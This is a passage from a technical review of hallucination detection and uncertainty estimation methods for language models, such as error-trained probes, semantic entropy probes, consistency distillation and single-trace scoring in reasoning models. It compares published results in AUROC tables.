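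The labels are far from perfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. To test the labelling procedure, Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 known errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The procedure caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. They call the labelling expensive but give no price. Their main probes used about 25,000 labelled answers.

A linear probe gives every token a probability of belonging to an invented entity, and the entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. An error may be in only part of an entity. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the last digits may be the only informative tokens. So the probe learns from every token separately early in training, then mainly from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

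Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. This can make errors easier to detect, but it also changes the model's answers. Without a limit on these changes, Llama 3.1 8B's answers won only 36% of comparisons against the original model's, and its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 71% to 63%. Penalising differences from the original model's token probabilities restored both and reduced the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

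Semantic entropy was computed for each entity by giving the model its own answer up to the start of the entity and sampling ten continuations, each up to twice as long as the entity. GPT-4.1 then judged which continuations had the same meaning. An answer with 30 entities therefore requires 300 short continuations.

The table gives the AUROC for each method. HealthBench (medical questions) and MATH (mathematics problems) were not in the training data.

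| Test | Model | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact (long answers) | Llama 8B | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact (long answers) | Llama 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long answers) | Llama 8B | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench (long answers) | Llama 70B | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Llama 8B | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
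| TriviaQA (short answers) | Llama 70B | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | Llama 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | Llama 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Both probes did much better than semantic entropy on long answers. Part of the gap probably comes from how Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy. Their version would count a year and a city as disagreement after "She was born in", though both could be true. Farquhar and colleagues' method for long texts avoids this by asking specific questions about each claim, but Obeso and colleagues did not test it. On short answers and mathematics, where semantic entropy works in its usual form, the linear probe for the 8B model only matched it. The TriviaQA figures are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the test kept only questions that a model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

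Asking the models directly did not work well on long answers. Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from an answer and asked the model whether the sentence contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers.

The LoRA probes caught 68% of the invented entities in LongFact for the 8B model and 72% for the 70B model, at a threshold that also flags 10% of the correct entities. In an answer with 40 correct entities and 10 invented ones, they would flag about seven of the invented entities and four of the correct ones. The probes also miss false relations between real things, such as crediting a real senator with blocking the wrong treaty, unless the labels cover the whole phrase.

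In another experiment, the system stopped and declined to answer whenever a token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, this raised Llama 70B's accuracy from 28% to 50% on the questions it answered, but reduced the share it answered from 76% to 19%. Wrong answers fell from 55% of all questions to about 9%, and right answers from 21% to about 10%. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use, partly because avoiding errors this way loses about half of the correct answers.

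### Using one model to check another

Labels for one model's answers can also help train a probe for another model. Obeso and colleagues trained probes for Mistral Small 24B on its own answers and on Llama 8B's, and the AUROCs differed by at most 0.02. A company could therefore reuse a labelled dataset when it replaces its model, though it would still have to train a new probe.

Probes also worked on text written by another model, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on their own model's text. This suggests that the probes do not depend mainly on the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer. They may instead use the reading model's knowledge of the subject, or features that invented details share. Larger models made better detectors, which fits the first explanation.

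*Grounding Probes* (2026) extends this approach by applying linear probes to a separate "observer" model that reads the finished text. A service can use this method with commercial models whose hidden states are private, but the observer has to process the whole text. The study used RAGTruth, a dataset of responses based on source passages, in which people marked unsupported content. The probe's AUROC was 0.894 when all responses were pooled and 0.859 when averaged across tasks. The pooled score was higher because it partly reflected differences in error rates between tasks. The study did not test a probe on the writing model's own hidden states, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using an observer.

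Hussain and Kantarcioglu, by contrast, found that DRIFT and SAPLMA did no better than chance on RAGTruth, which they call an unsolved benchmark. But they used only 500 responses, 400 of them for training, and on their main model DRIFT had to fit weights to 49,164 features. The result from *Grounding Probes* suggests that the hidden states contain usable information about these errors and that the smaller experiment failed to extract it.

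Tests on larger models are still rare. Shelmanov and colleagues released heads for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026), in *Gaokerena*, added uncertainty heads to two small Persian medical models. Obeso and colleagues tested models of up to about 70 billion parameters, as did Hussain and Kantarcioglu. In the second study, SAPLMA's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.87 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B, but larger models had no consistent advantage on HaluBench.

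### What happens when the questions change

A service's users will ask questions that differ from those in any training set. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to see how quickly performance falls as the difference grows. They used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve when a system discards the most uncertain ones first. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random.

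The table shows their results for short answers by Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three question-answering datasets. SAPLMA here uses hidden states from a middle layer. The probability of the whole answer, which gives essentially the same information as G-NLL, needs no training, so its result is the same throughout the table.

| Training data | SAPLMA | Uncertainty head | Probability of the answer |
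| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

The probes had only a small advantage on familiar questions and lost it when the data changed. For Gemma 2 9B, SAPLMA scored below the probability of the answer even on familiar questions, at 0.58 against 0.64. The decline was smaller when a language model, rather than an automatic measure of consistency with the reference, graded the answers. SAPLMA then scored 0.68 on familiar data and 0.45 after training on one dataset from a different task.

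Training helped more on long answers and summaries, where the probability of the answer was useless. SAPLMA scored 0.32 for both models on familiar data but never exceeded 0.12 with any other training data.

These results are much worse than those of Shelmanov and colleagues and of Obeso and colleagues, whose predictors worked well on new subjects. Their tests changed the subject but mostly kept the same task, and they scored individual claims or entities instead of whole answers. Their predictors also had far more training data. Stacey and colleagues used 1,800 examples for each probe and found a similar pattern with up to four times as many, still far fewer than the 57,671 claims used to train the uncertainty head. Nobody has yet determined how much each of these differences matters. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) supports the distinction between subject and task, since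 its probes transferred reasonably well to new datasets in the same field but not consistently to other fields.

Stacey and colleagues also found that attention weights are not always better features than hidden states. With the same probe design, attention weights and middle-layer hidden states did about equally well after training on many other datasets. After training on a different task, the hidden states scored 0.25 and the attention weights about 0.14. Shelmanov and colleagues had found attention better on new biographies, but that tests overfitting within one subject, not transfer to a new task. The choice of layer mattered even more, as last-layer hidden states scored −0.05 after training on a different task. Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer also transferred better than using only the last token.

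Another way to limit what a predictor learns about the subject matter of its training data is to give it less information. Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a network of about 650,000 parameters that receives only the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each of the first 64 tokens (*Shed-Hd*). With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the network did better than hidden-state probes on question datasets outside its training data. However, all three of their datasets contain factual questions, and Stacey and colleagues found that token probabilities are a weak basis for a probe.

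The hidden states still contain information about errors when the task changes. Stacey and colleagues could train a good linear probe on each dataset separately, so the direction that separates right from wrong answers must differ between datasets. Lee and colleagues likewise found that the directions for different datasets were roughly at right angles, so a probe trained on one would give almost random scores on another.

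A service can reduce the damage by relying on the probe less when questions are unfamiliar. Stacey and colleagues measured how far each answer's hidden state was from the training data, relative to the normal spread of that data, and gave more weight to the answer's probability as the distance grew. For Llama, this combination scored 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 after training on many other datasets and 0.57 in the three harder settings. It kept the probe's advantage where there was one and otherwise matched the untrained score. Their version ranks each answer against the whole test set, so a live service would need a fixed set of past answers for the comparison. The method also fails on long answers, because the probability it falls back on is no better than chance for them.

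## Predictors trained to imitate the disagreement among samples

A small predictor can learn to estimate uncertainty without answers marked right or wrong. In consistency distillation, researchers sample several answers to each training question, measure how much they disagree, and train the predictor to estimate that score from a single answer or from the question alone. Because the sampling happens once, in advance, users' queries need no extra generations.

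Sampling ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions takes as much computation as full sampling on 2,000 live queries. At the list prices used earlier, ten extra samples cost $0.08 for the document example and $2 for the reasoning example, so the whole set would cost $160 or $4,000, plus the cost of checking the answers for agreement. Labelling errors can be just as cheap, since Shelmanov and colleagues spent $100 per model on it. The more important advantage of training on disagreement is that it can be measured for any question, including users' own queries, which have no reference answers.

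The predictor misses the same errors that sampling misses. When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, sampling labels that answer "certain", and the predictor learns to treat answers to similar questions as certain too.

### How a semantic entropy probe works

Kossen and colleagues introduced the best-known predictor of this kind, the semantic entropy probe. For each training question, they saved the model's hidden states from a greedy answer and computed semantic entropy from ten samples. They used 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for full-sentence answers.

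The next step turns the entropies into two classes, high and low. The dividing line is the threshold that minimises

Σ (H − mean of the low group)² + Σ (H − mean of the high group)²

where H is a question's entropy and each sum runs over the questions in that group. Suppose four questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2. Dividing them between 0.3 and 0.9 gives a total of 0.09, while either of the other two divisions gives 0.42, so the threshold falls between 0.3 and 0.9. Splitting the questions into equal halves worked almost as well.

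Finally, logistic regression learns to predict the class from the hidden state, just as an error-trained probe learns to predict mistakes. It outputs the probability that the question has high semantic entropy, so the score is continuous even though the training labels are binary.

The probe can use the hidden state at the last token of either the question or the answer. Using the question gives the service a score after one forward pass, so it can decline to answer or run a search before the model writes anything. Kossen and colleagues found this version only slightly worse at predicting semantic entropy. The version that uses the answer distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset.

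The same procedure works with other ways of grouping answers. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of code generation, groups programs that behave the same way under symbolic execution, which analyses what a program does for whole classes of inputs. It then trains probes to predict the entropy over those groups.

### What the probe responds to

A high AUROC could mean that the probe detects the model's uncertainty, or only that it detects types of question whose answers tend to vary. Kossen and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, where every question comes with a passage containing the answer. They trained the probe without the passages, then added them to the test questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell. Since the questions were the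 same, their topic and wording cannot explain the change.

On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the probe seems to have predicted low entropy by detecting yes-or-no questions. BioASQ has many of these, and their entropy stays low because the answers have only two possible meanings. Kossen and colleagues suspected this shortcut because the AUROC for Llama-2-7B was very high even in the early layers. In a service with a similar mix of questions, a probe could score very well in testing while mostly detecting the format of the question.

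### Detecting errors on new tasks

Predicting entropy is useful only if it helps find wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues compared their semantic entropy probes with probes trained to predict errors, on five models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. On familiar datasets the two were about equal, with average differences in AUROC between −0.020 and +0.028. When each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the others, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC for every model, by 0.077 to 0.105 on short answers and by 0.022 and 0.062 in the two tests on full sentences.

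They suggest that disagreement is easier to learn because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Probes predicted semantic entropy more accurately than they predicted correctness, which supports this explanation. The overfitting to subject matter described earlier is another possible reason. But the lead was particularly large on BioASQ, so one unusual dataset may account for much of the average lead.

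Later studies are less favourable to probes trained on disagreement. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of probe on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The error-trained probe was clearly better on two of three datasets, though they tested only familiar data. In a larger experiment, described below, Ni, Bi and colleagues found that error labels were better on average even on unseen datasets.

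### The remaining gap to full sampling

Kossen and colleagues say that their probes do not match ten-sample semantic entropy, but they show the gap only in bar charts. Phillips and colleagues report numbers, and the table shows their AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over their four models. MedicalQA consists of medical exam questions rewritten without their answer options.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy, ten samples | Semantic entropy probe | Error-trained probe | Both probes combined |
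| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.824 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.732 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.662 |

The semantic entropy probe scored between 0.04 and 0.09 lower than full sampling, and the gap varied a lot between models. For Gemma 3 4B, the probe matched full sampling to within 0.004 on TriviaQA and BioASQ. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, it scored 0.723, against 0.884 for full sampling. For Ministral 8B on MedicalQA, it scored 0.539, barely better than guessing, against 0.772. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so single results are uncertain by about 0.04, but the largest gaps are much bigger than that.

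These probes could probably be improved. Phillips and colleagues trained them on 700 questions per dataset and used only the hidden state before the answer. Training on more data and adding the hidden state after the answer might narrow the gap.

Combining the two probes nearly closed the gap on TriviaQA, though it requires labelled errors. The combination may help because the error-trained probe can distinguish between answers with the same semantic entropy. Many of Qwen3-4B's TriviaQA answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, but the error-trained probe often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

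### Predictors with a different target

Some predictors resemble consistency distillation but are not trained on measured disagreement. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) starts from a sampling method that skips the entailment test. The method converts five answers into embeddings and calculates uncertainty as one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. Small differences in wording have little effect on this score. For example, the entailment classifier treated "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body" as different answers, although their cosine similarity was 0.974.

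Their amortised version moves most of the computation into training. It replaces the five answers with random vectors, which take far less computation to draw than answers take to write. A small network takes the language model's internal representation of the text so far and outputs a probability distribution over vectors that stand for the meaning of the whole text. The network is trained so that a vector drawn from this distribution contains enough information to reconstruct the embedding of the complete text. When the model answers a question, the method draws several vectors at every token and measures how similar they are. The score is based on the median similarity over all tokens, corrected for length.

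Grewal and colleagues fine-tuned three models with up to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of short questions. The amortised score beat the length-normalised probability of the answer in all six combinations of model and test set. It generally did worse than the five-answer version, except on Mistral, where the two were comparable. The length-normalised probability was the only single-answer score in the comparison, and in other studies it often does worse than the plain probability, so it is unclear whether the amortised score would beat G-NLL, which needs no training.

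MetaUE, from Zhu and colleagues, estimates uncertainty using only the prompt. A frozen text encoder with 2 billion parameters embeds the prompt, and a small network is trained to predict Logit Magnitude, the score based on the raw token scores of one answer, from that embedding. Because this target doesn't measure disagreement among samples, MetaUE's results are not evidence about consistency distillation, but they do show how well uncertainty can be predicted from a prompt alone.

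For Qwen3.5-4B on NewsQA, MetaUE had an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.750 for Logit Magnitude with early stopping and 0.761 for semantic entropy. Replacing MetaUE's encoder with BGE-M3 lowered its AUROC to 0.632. Correctness labels worked better as a training target than any of the three single-answer scores that Zhu and colleagues tried. Since MetaUE never uses the answer, it gives the same score to a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt. It is best suited to deciding in advance how to handle a query.

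### Errors that the training labels miss

In *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, Bono, Belotti and Palmonari counted how often sampling gives a misleading label. Entity linking means matching a name in a table to the right database entry, for example deciding whether "Paris" means the city in France or the one in Texas. They asked five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to link about 2,000 names, ten times each at a temperature of 1.

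For 1–10% of the names, depending on the model, all ten answers were wrong and identical. Gemma-2-9B never gave the right entry for 19% of the names, and in more than half of those cases its ten answers were identical. The smaller Gemma-2-2B never gave the right entry for 42% of the names, but its answers were identical in only one in seven of those cases. This matches the earlier findings on self-consistent errors in stronger models.

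Bono and colleagues then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the entropy of the ten answers. Its inputs are the highest token probability and the entropy of the next-token distribution at each of the first ten tokens of one answer, so it also works with commercial models that provide this information. The predictor was better than perplexity at finding names that a model usually got wrong. It was generally worse than full sampling, but came close for the two most accurate models. Between 200 and 400 training examples were enough for stable results.

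The sampling temperature also affects the labels. In *HACK* (2025), Mistral models produced more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Labels collected at a low temperature would therefore mark more errors as certain. But Bono and colleagues found that very high temperatures add variation unrelated to the model's uncertainty about the answer.

A second model can catch some of these errors, but probably not all. In an exploratory check, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from other providers often make the same confident errors. The paper attributes these errors more to shared bias than to random variation in sampling.

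### Adding a small number of correct answers

A few labelled questions can correct much of what disagreement misses. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) present EliCal, a method that trains a predictor first on self-consistency and then on questions with known answers. They collected about 568,000 training questions from five factual datasets and generated a greedy answer and 20 sampled answers to each. The predictor's target is the share of the 20 samples that agree with the greedy answer in the first stage, and the share that are correct in the second.

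The predictor consists of LoRA matrices, the small trainable additions described earlier, and a linear layer that outputs a confidence score at the last token of the question. The original weights stay frozen. To keep the model's answers unchanged, a server would have to process the question twice, with the LoRA matrices for the score and without them for the answer, which is still much less work than generating 20 answers.

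The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B, with averages weighted by dataset size. The last two columns show two of the familiar datasets separately: 2Wiki, whose questions require combining several facts, and ParaRel, whose questions come from templates.

| Method | Familiar datasets | Unseen datasets | 2Wiki | ParaRel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.736 | 0.702 | 0.554 | 0.629 |
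| Predictor trained on agreement only | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.544 | 0.621 |
| Predictor trained on 1,000 labelled questions only | 0.734 | 0.773 | 0.762 | 0.786 |
| EliCal with 1,000 labelled questions | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.821 | 0.843 |
| Predictor trained on all questions with labels | 0.862 | 0.858 | 0.840 | 0.881 |

The predictor trained only on agreement came within 0.024 of full sampling on familiar datasets and within 0.005 on unseen ones. These losses are much smaller than in the tests by Phillips and colleagues, probably because this predictor was larger and was trained on several hundred times as many questions.

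The predictor also had the same weaknesses as its training labels. On 2Wiki, agreement among 20 samples predicted errors hardly better than chance, and so did the predictor. Adding 1,000 labelled questions to its training raised the AUROC from 0.544 to 0.821. Training on those questions alone gave 0.762, so training on agreement first still helped.

These results are mixed evidence for the claim that disagreement is a better training target for unfamiliar questions. Training on the 1,000 labelled questions alone gave a higher average on the unseen datasets than training on agreement alone, 0.773 against 0.697. Much of that lead came from one large dataset, PopQA, and agreement did better on two of the five. All the unseen datasets also contained factual questions much like the training data. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, which differ more from the training data, EliCal did better than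 a predictor trained only on correctness, even when both used all the labels.

Ni and colleagues also varied the number of samples behind each training label:

| Samples per question | Agreement among that many samples | Predictor trained on that agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.707 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.715 |
| 10 | 0.728 | 0.714 |
| 20 | 0.736 | 0.712 |

These are averages over the familiar datasets. With two samples, the predictor was more reliable than the scores it learned from. Agreement between two answers is a very noisy measure for any one question, but much of the noise averages out over half a million questions. Using two samples instead of 20 would have reduced the sampled answers from 11.4 million to 1.1 million with almost no loss. A company with plenty of unlabelled questions should therefore use more questions and fewer samples for each.

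### Teaching the model to state the confidence

All these predictors are separate components, and most need access to the model's internals. Another approach is to fine-tune the model to write the distilled confidence after its answer. The score then takes only a few extra tokens and is available to anyone who can read the text.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this on Gemma 3 4B, with mixed results. He publicly registered his plan and success criteria before running the experiment. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence in nearly all its answers, and the AUROC of that confidence on TriviaQA was 0.554. For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and converted the number of correct ones into a confidence between 5% and 95%. He planned to train only on questions whose most common answer was correct.

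Training on the filtered examples lowered the AUROC to 0.509 and reduced the model's accuracy on the questions by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the examples with low confidence, so the model learned to state high confidence every time.

In an unplanned second run, Cacioli dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, but accuracy still fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both runs, so the wrong answers in the second training set are unlikely to be the main cause. The model also gave its confidence as either 5% or 95% nearly every time. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77% of those it rated at 95%, so the ratings were not usable as probabilities. A linear probe trained on correctness reached an AUROC of 0.837 on the same model without changing its answers.

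Cacioli reports that the distilled confidence loses 22.5% compared with ten-sample self-consistency, which had an AUROC of 0.999. But that "self-consistency" score counts how many of the ten samples are correct, which requires the answer key, so a live service couldn't use it. Real self-consistency would give full confidence to ten identical wrong answers, while this score gives them zero. The 22.5% therefore doesn't measure how much distillation loses against real sampling. The training targets also used the answer key, so the experiment is closer to training on labelled errors than to consistency distillation.

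Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, ran a stronger test on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They sampled 20 reasoning traces for each training question from TriviaQA and replaced the confidence stated in each trace with a new figure. In one trace, the model wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The researchers changed this to 66, both in the reasoning and after the answer. They used another model to remove traces whose wording no longer fitted the new number, then fine-tuned the base version of each model on 10,000 of the remaining traces.

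They compared three sources for the new figure: the share of samples that gave the same answer, the share that were correct, and the output of a probe trained on correctness, averaged over the question's traces. Only the first is true consistency distillation. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, and AUROC. The unseen datasets are three other sets of factual questions.

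| Model and source of the confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, unseen | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Qwen, agreement | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.876 | 0.753 |
| Qwen, share correct | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Qwen, probe | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.930 | 0.785 |
| Ministral, original model | 0.247 | 0.634 | 0.669 | 0.636 |
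| Ministral, agreement | 0.052 | 0.169 | 0.809 | 0.722 |
| Ministral, share correct | 0.123 | 0.251 | 0.826 | 0.734 |
| Ministral, probe | 0.031 | 0.089 | 0.894 | 0.789 |

Training on agreement improved every measure for both models without using correct answers. The trained models ranked answers about as well as models trained on the share correct. Accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% to 74.8% for Qwen on TriviaQA, whereas it had fallen with Gemma. It rose by a similar amount when the researchers kept the original confidence figures, so the gain came from fine-tuning the base version, not from the new figures.

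The probe was the best source on all four measures. Xi and colleagues think its scores are easier to learn because they depend only on information already present in the model's hidden states. The share of correct samples was a more accurate estimate of how often the model gets each question right, but it includes variation that the model could only memorise. On the 13.4% of questions where the probe's score was far above the level of agreement among samples, the agreement labels underestimated the model's accuracy by 0.38 on average, and the model trained on them reproduced this error.

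Training the probe on correctness labels did not remove the worst problem, which was high confidence in wrong answers that the model gave consistently. In a further test, Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the original model chose the same wrong answer every time, average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89 for every method, including 0.67 for the probe.

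## Scoring a single chain of thought in reasoning models

With a reasoning model, every extra sample is another trace of several thousand tokens, so ten extra samples make a query use about eleven times as much compute. But one trace also contains more evidence of uncertainty than a short answer does, because the model may try one approach, abandon it, check a result and change its conclusion. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that a single trace may therefore already contain some of the uncertainty that an ordinary model shows only across several samples. The probability of the final answer is a poor measure of this uncertainty, because the model has usually settled on that answer before writing it.

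### Why the final answer looks certain

The probability of an answer a to a question x is an average over all the traces r that the model could write:

p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

Suppose 60% of a model's traces conclude that the answer is 12 and 40% conclude that it is 15, and after each trace the model gives that trace's conclusion as its answer with probability 0.99. The overall probability of 12 is about 0.6, which fairly describes the model's uncertainty. But a service with only one trace can measure only p(a | x, r), the probability of the answer given the question and that trace, which is 0.99 whichever answer the trace reached.

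*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured this effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It compared Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to reason first, and a version trained to reason. The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio (1 is perfect, 0 is random). "Agreement" means self-consistency over ten samples.

| Dataset | Probability: direct | Probability: prompted | Probability: trained | Agreement: direct | Agreement: prompted | Agreement: trained |
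| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVista (visual maths) | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert questions) | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (animal breeds) | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

On MathVista, accuracy rose from 64% for direct answers to 80% for the model trained to reason, but the answer's probability no longer helped find the remaining errors. Agreement improved with reasoning on every dataset except the pet images, where reasoning did not improve accuracy either.

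To find the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA traces that mentioned the predicted answer, masked each mention, and recomputed the answer's probability. The ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21, so the high probability came largely from the answer already being in the text. On MathVista, masking random tokens made the scores much worse, perhaps because it removed reasoning that the answer depended on, so the test is harder to interpret on that dataset.

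There is similar evidence for text-only models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights, then fitted a linear combination of six scores to predict correctness. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the answer's log-probability had a positive weight without reasoning and a negative one with it. This means that with reasoning on, a more probable answer was more likely to be wrong when the other five scores were held fixed. The reversal does not hold for every model, since the 32-billion-parameter model had a negative weight both with and without reasoning.

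### Averages and profiles over the trace

Token probabilities from the chain of thought are more useful than those from the answer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of maths word problems. Averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower calibration error than averaging over the answer alone for every model on every dataset, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

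*U-Space* (Braun, Loose et al., 2026) tested larger and newer reasoning models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The average entropy of the next-token distribution over one trace had an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.678 for semantic entropy from ten sampled answers. Generating ten times as much text barely improved the AUROC, though neither score is very reliable.

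U-Lens improves on average entropy by adding information from the hidden state. It starts from lists of words that express doubt or certainty. For each of several kinds of doubt, such as ambiguity and missing information, it finds the direction in the hidden state that makes the doubt words more likely and the certainty words less likely. It then measures how strongly the hidden state at the end of the trace points in those directions and multiplies the result by the average entropy. This raised the AUROC to 0.711 without any labelled answers. The method requires access to the model's internals and a one-time estimate for each model of how changes in a middle layer affect the output.

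An average also discards the order of the tokens. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, instead treat uncertainty as a curve that changes over the trace. At each token they compute three measures:

- the entropy of the next-token distribution
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token
- an estimate of how much that probability would change if the model's weights were slightly different

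Computing each measure for both the next token and the eventual answer gives six curves. Five numbers summarise each curve: its average near the beginning, in the middle and near the end, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A logistic regression trained on right and wrong answers then combines the 30 numbers.

Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct traces than in incorrect ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the AUROC was between 0.727 and 0.807 for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On the logic puzzles in ProntoQA, it ranged from 0.519, barely above chance, to 0.799.

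With only the first 300 tokens of a GSM8K trace, the AUROC reached 0.801 for the best model, so a service could abandon some bad traces early. Only the next-token curves are available at that point, because the others require the eventual answer. The third measure also requires a backward pass through the network for every token, which adds a lot of computation. Classifiers based on just one of the first two measures still reached an AUROC of up to 0.78, so a service could probably leave out the third.

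### Asking for the answer again

*TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a profile of this kind with a second request for the answer. When the trace is complete, the method appends an end-of-reasoning marker and the words "The final answer is". The model then writes an answer of at most 16 tokens by greedy decoding. This takes very little computation because the server can reuse the stored keys and values for the trace.

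In their illustration, a model has to solve 3(x − 2) = 24. Its trace correctly reaches x − 2 = 8 and then x = 10, but it gives 8 as its final answer. When asked again, it answers 10. The original answer may have had a high probability, since 8 appears in the trace, but the mismatch between the two answers shows that something is wrong.

Across the tests, the original and re-elicited answers matched for 87.6% of correct traces and 24.7% of incorrect ones. At these rates, if a model were right 70% of the time, 89% of matching answers would be right, compared with 28% of non-matching ones.

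TrAC uses this match together with four measures of how probable the new answer's tokens were. It also uses a 27-number profile of the original response, which includes the average log-probability and entropy in each of eight equal stretches. A logistic regression trained on correctness labels combines these into one score. The average AUROC was 0.834 for the re-elicitation features alone, 0.789 for the profile alone, and 0.894 for both together. Re-elicitation had an AUROC of only 0.681 when the trace came from a different question, so the result depends on the trace itself.

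Yu and colleagues tested six reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on five sets of maths problems:

| Dataset | TrAC, one trace | Agreement among eight traces | TrAC combined with eight traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.896 | 0.849 | 0.902 |
| MATH-500 | 0.931 | 0.937 | 0.962 |
| Minerva | 0.760 | 0.764 | 0.794 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.940 | 0.914 | 0.954 |
| AIME | 0.944 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
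| Average | 0.894 | 0.878 | 0.916 |

TrAC's average AUROC is 1.8% higher than that of eight-sample self-consistency, and it adds only 2% to the latency of a single trace. The server generated the eight traces in parallel, so they took only 2.39 times as long as one, but they contain about eight times as many tokens. Unlike self-consistency, TrAC requires labels, but labels alone don't explain its lead, since a logistic regression trained on the eight answers' votes and the token profile reached an AUROC of only 0.871.

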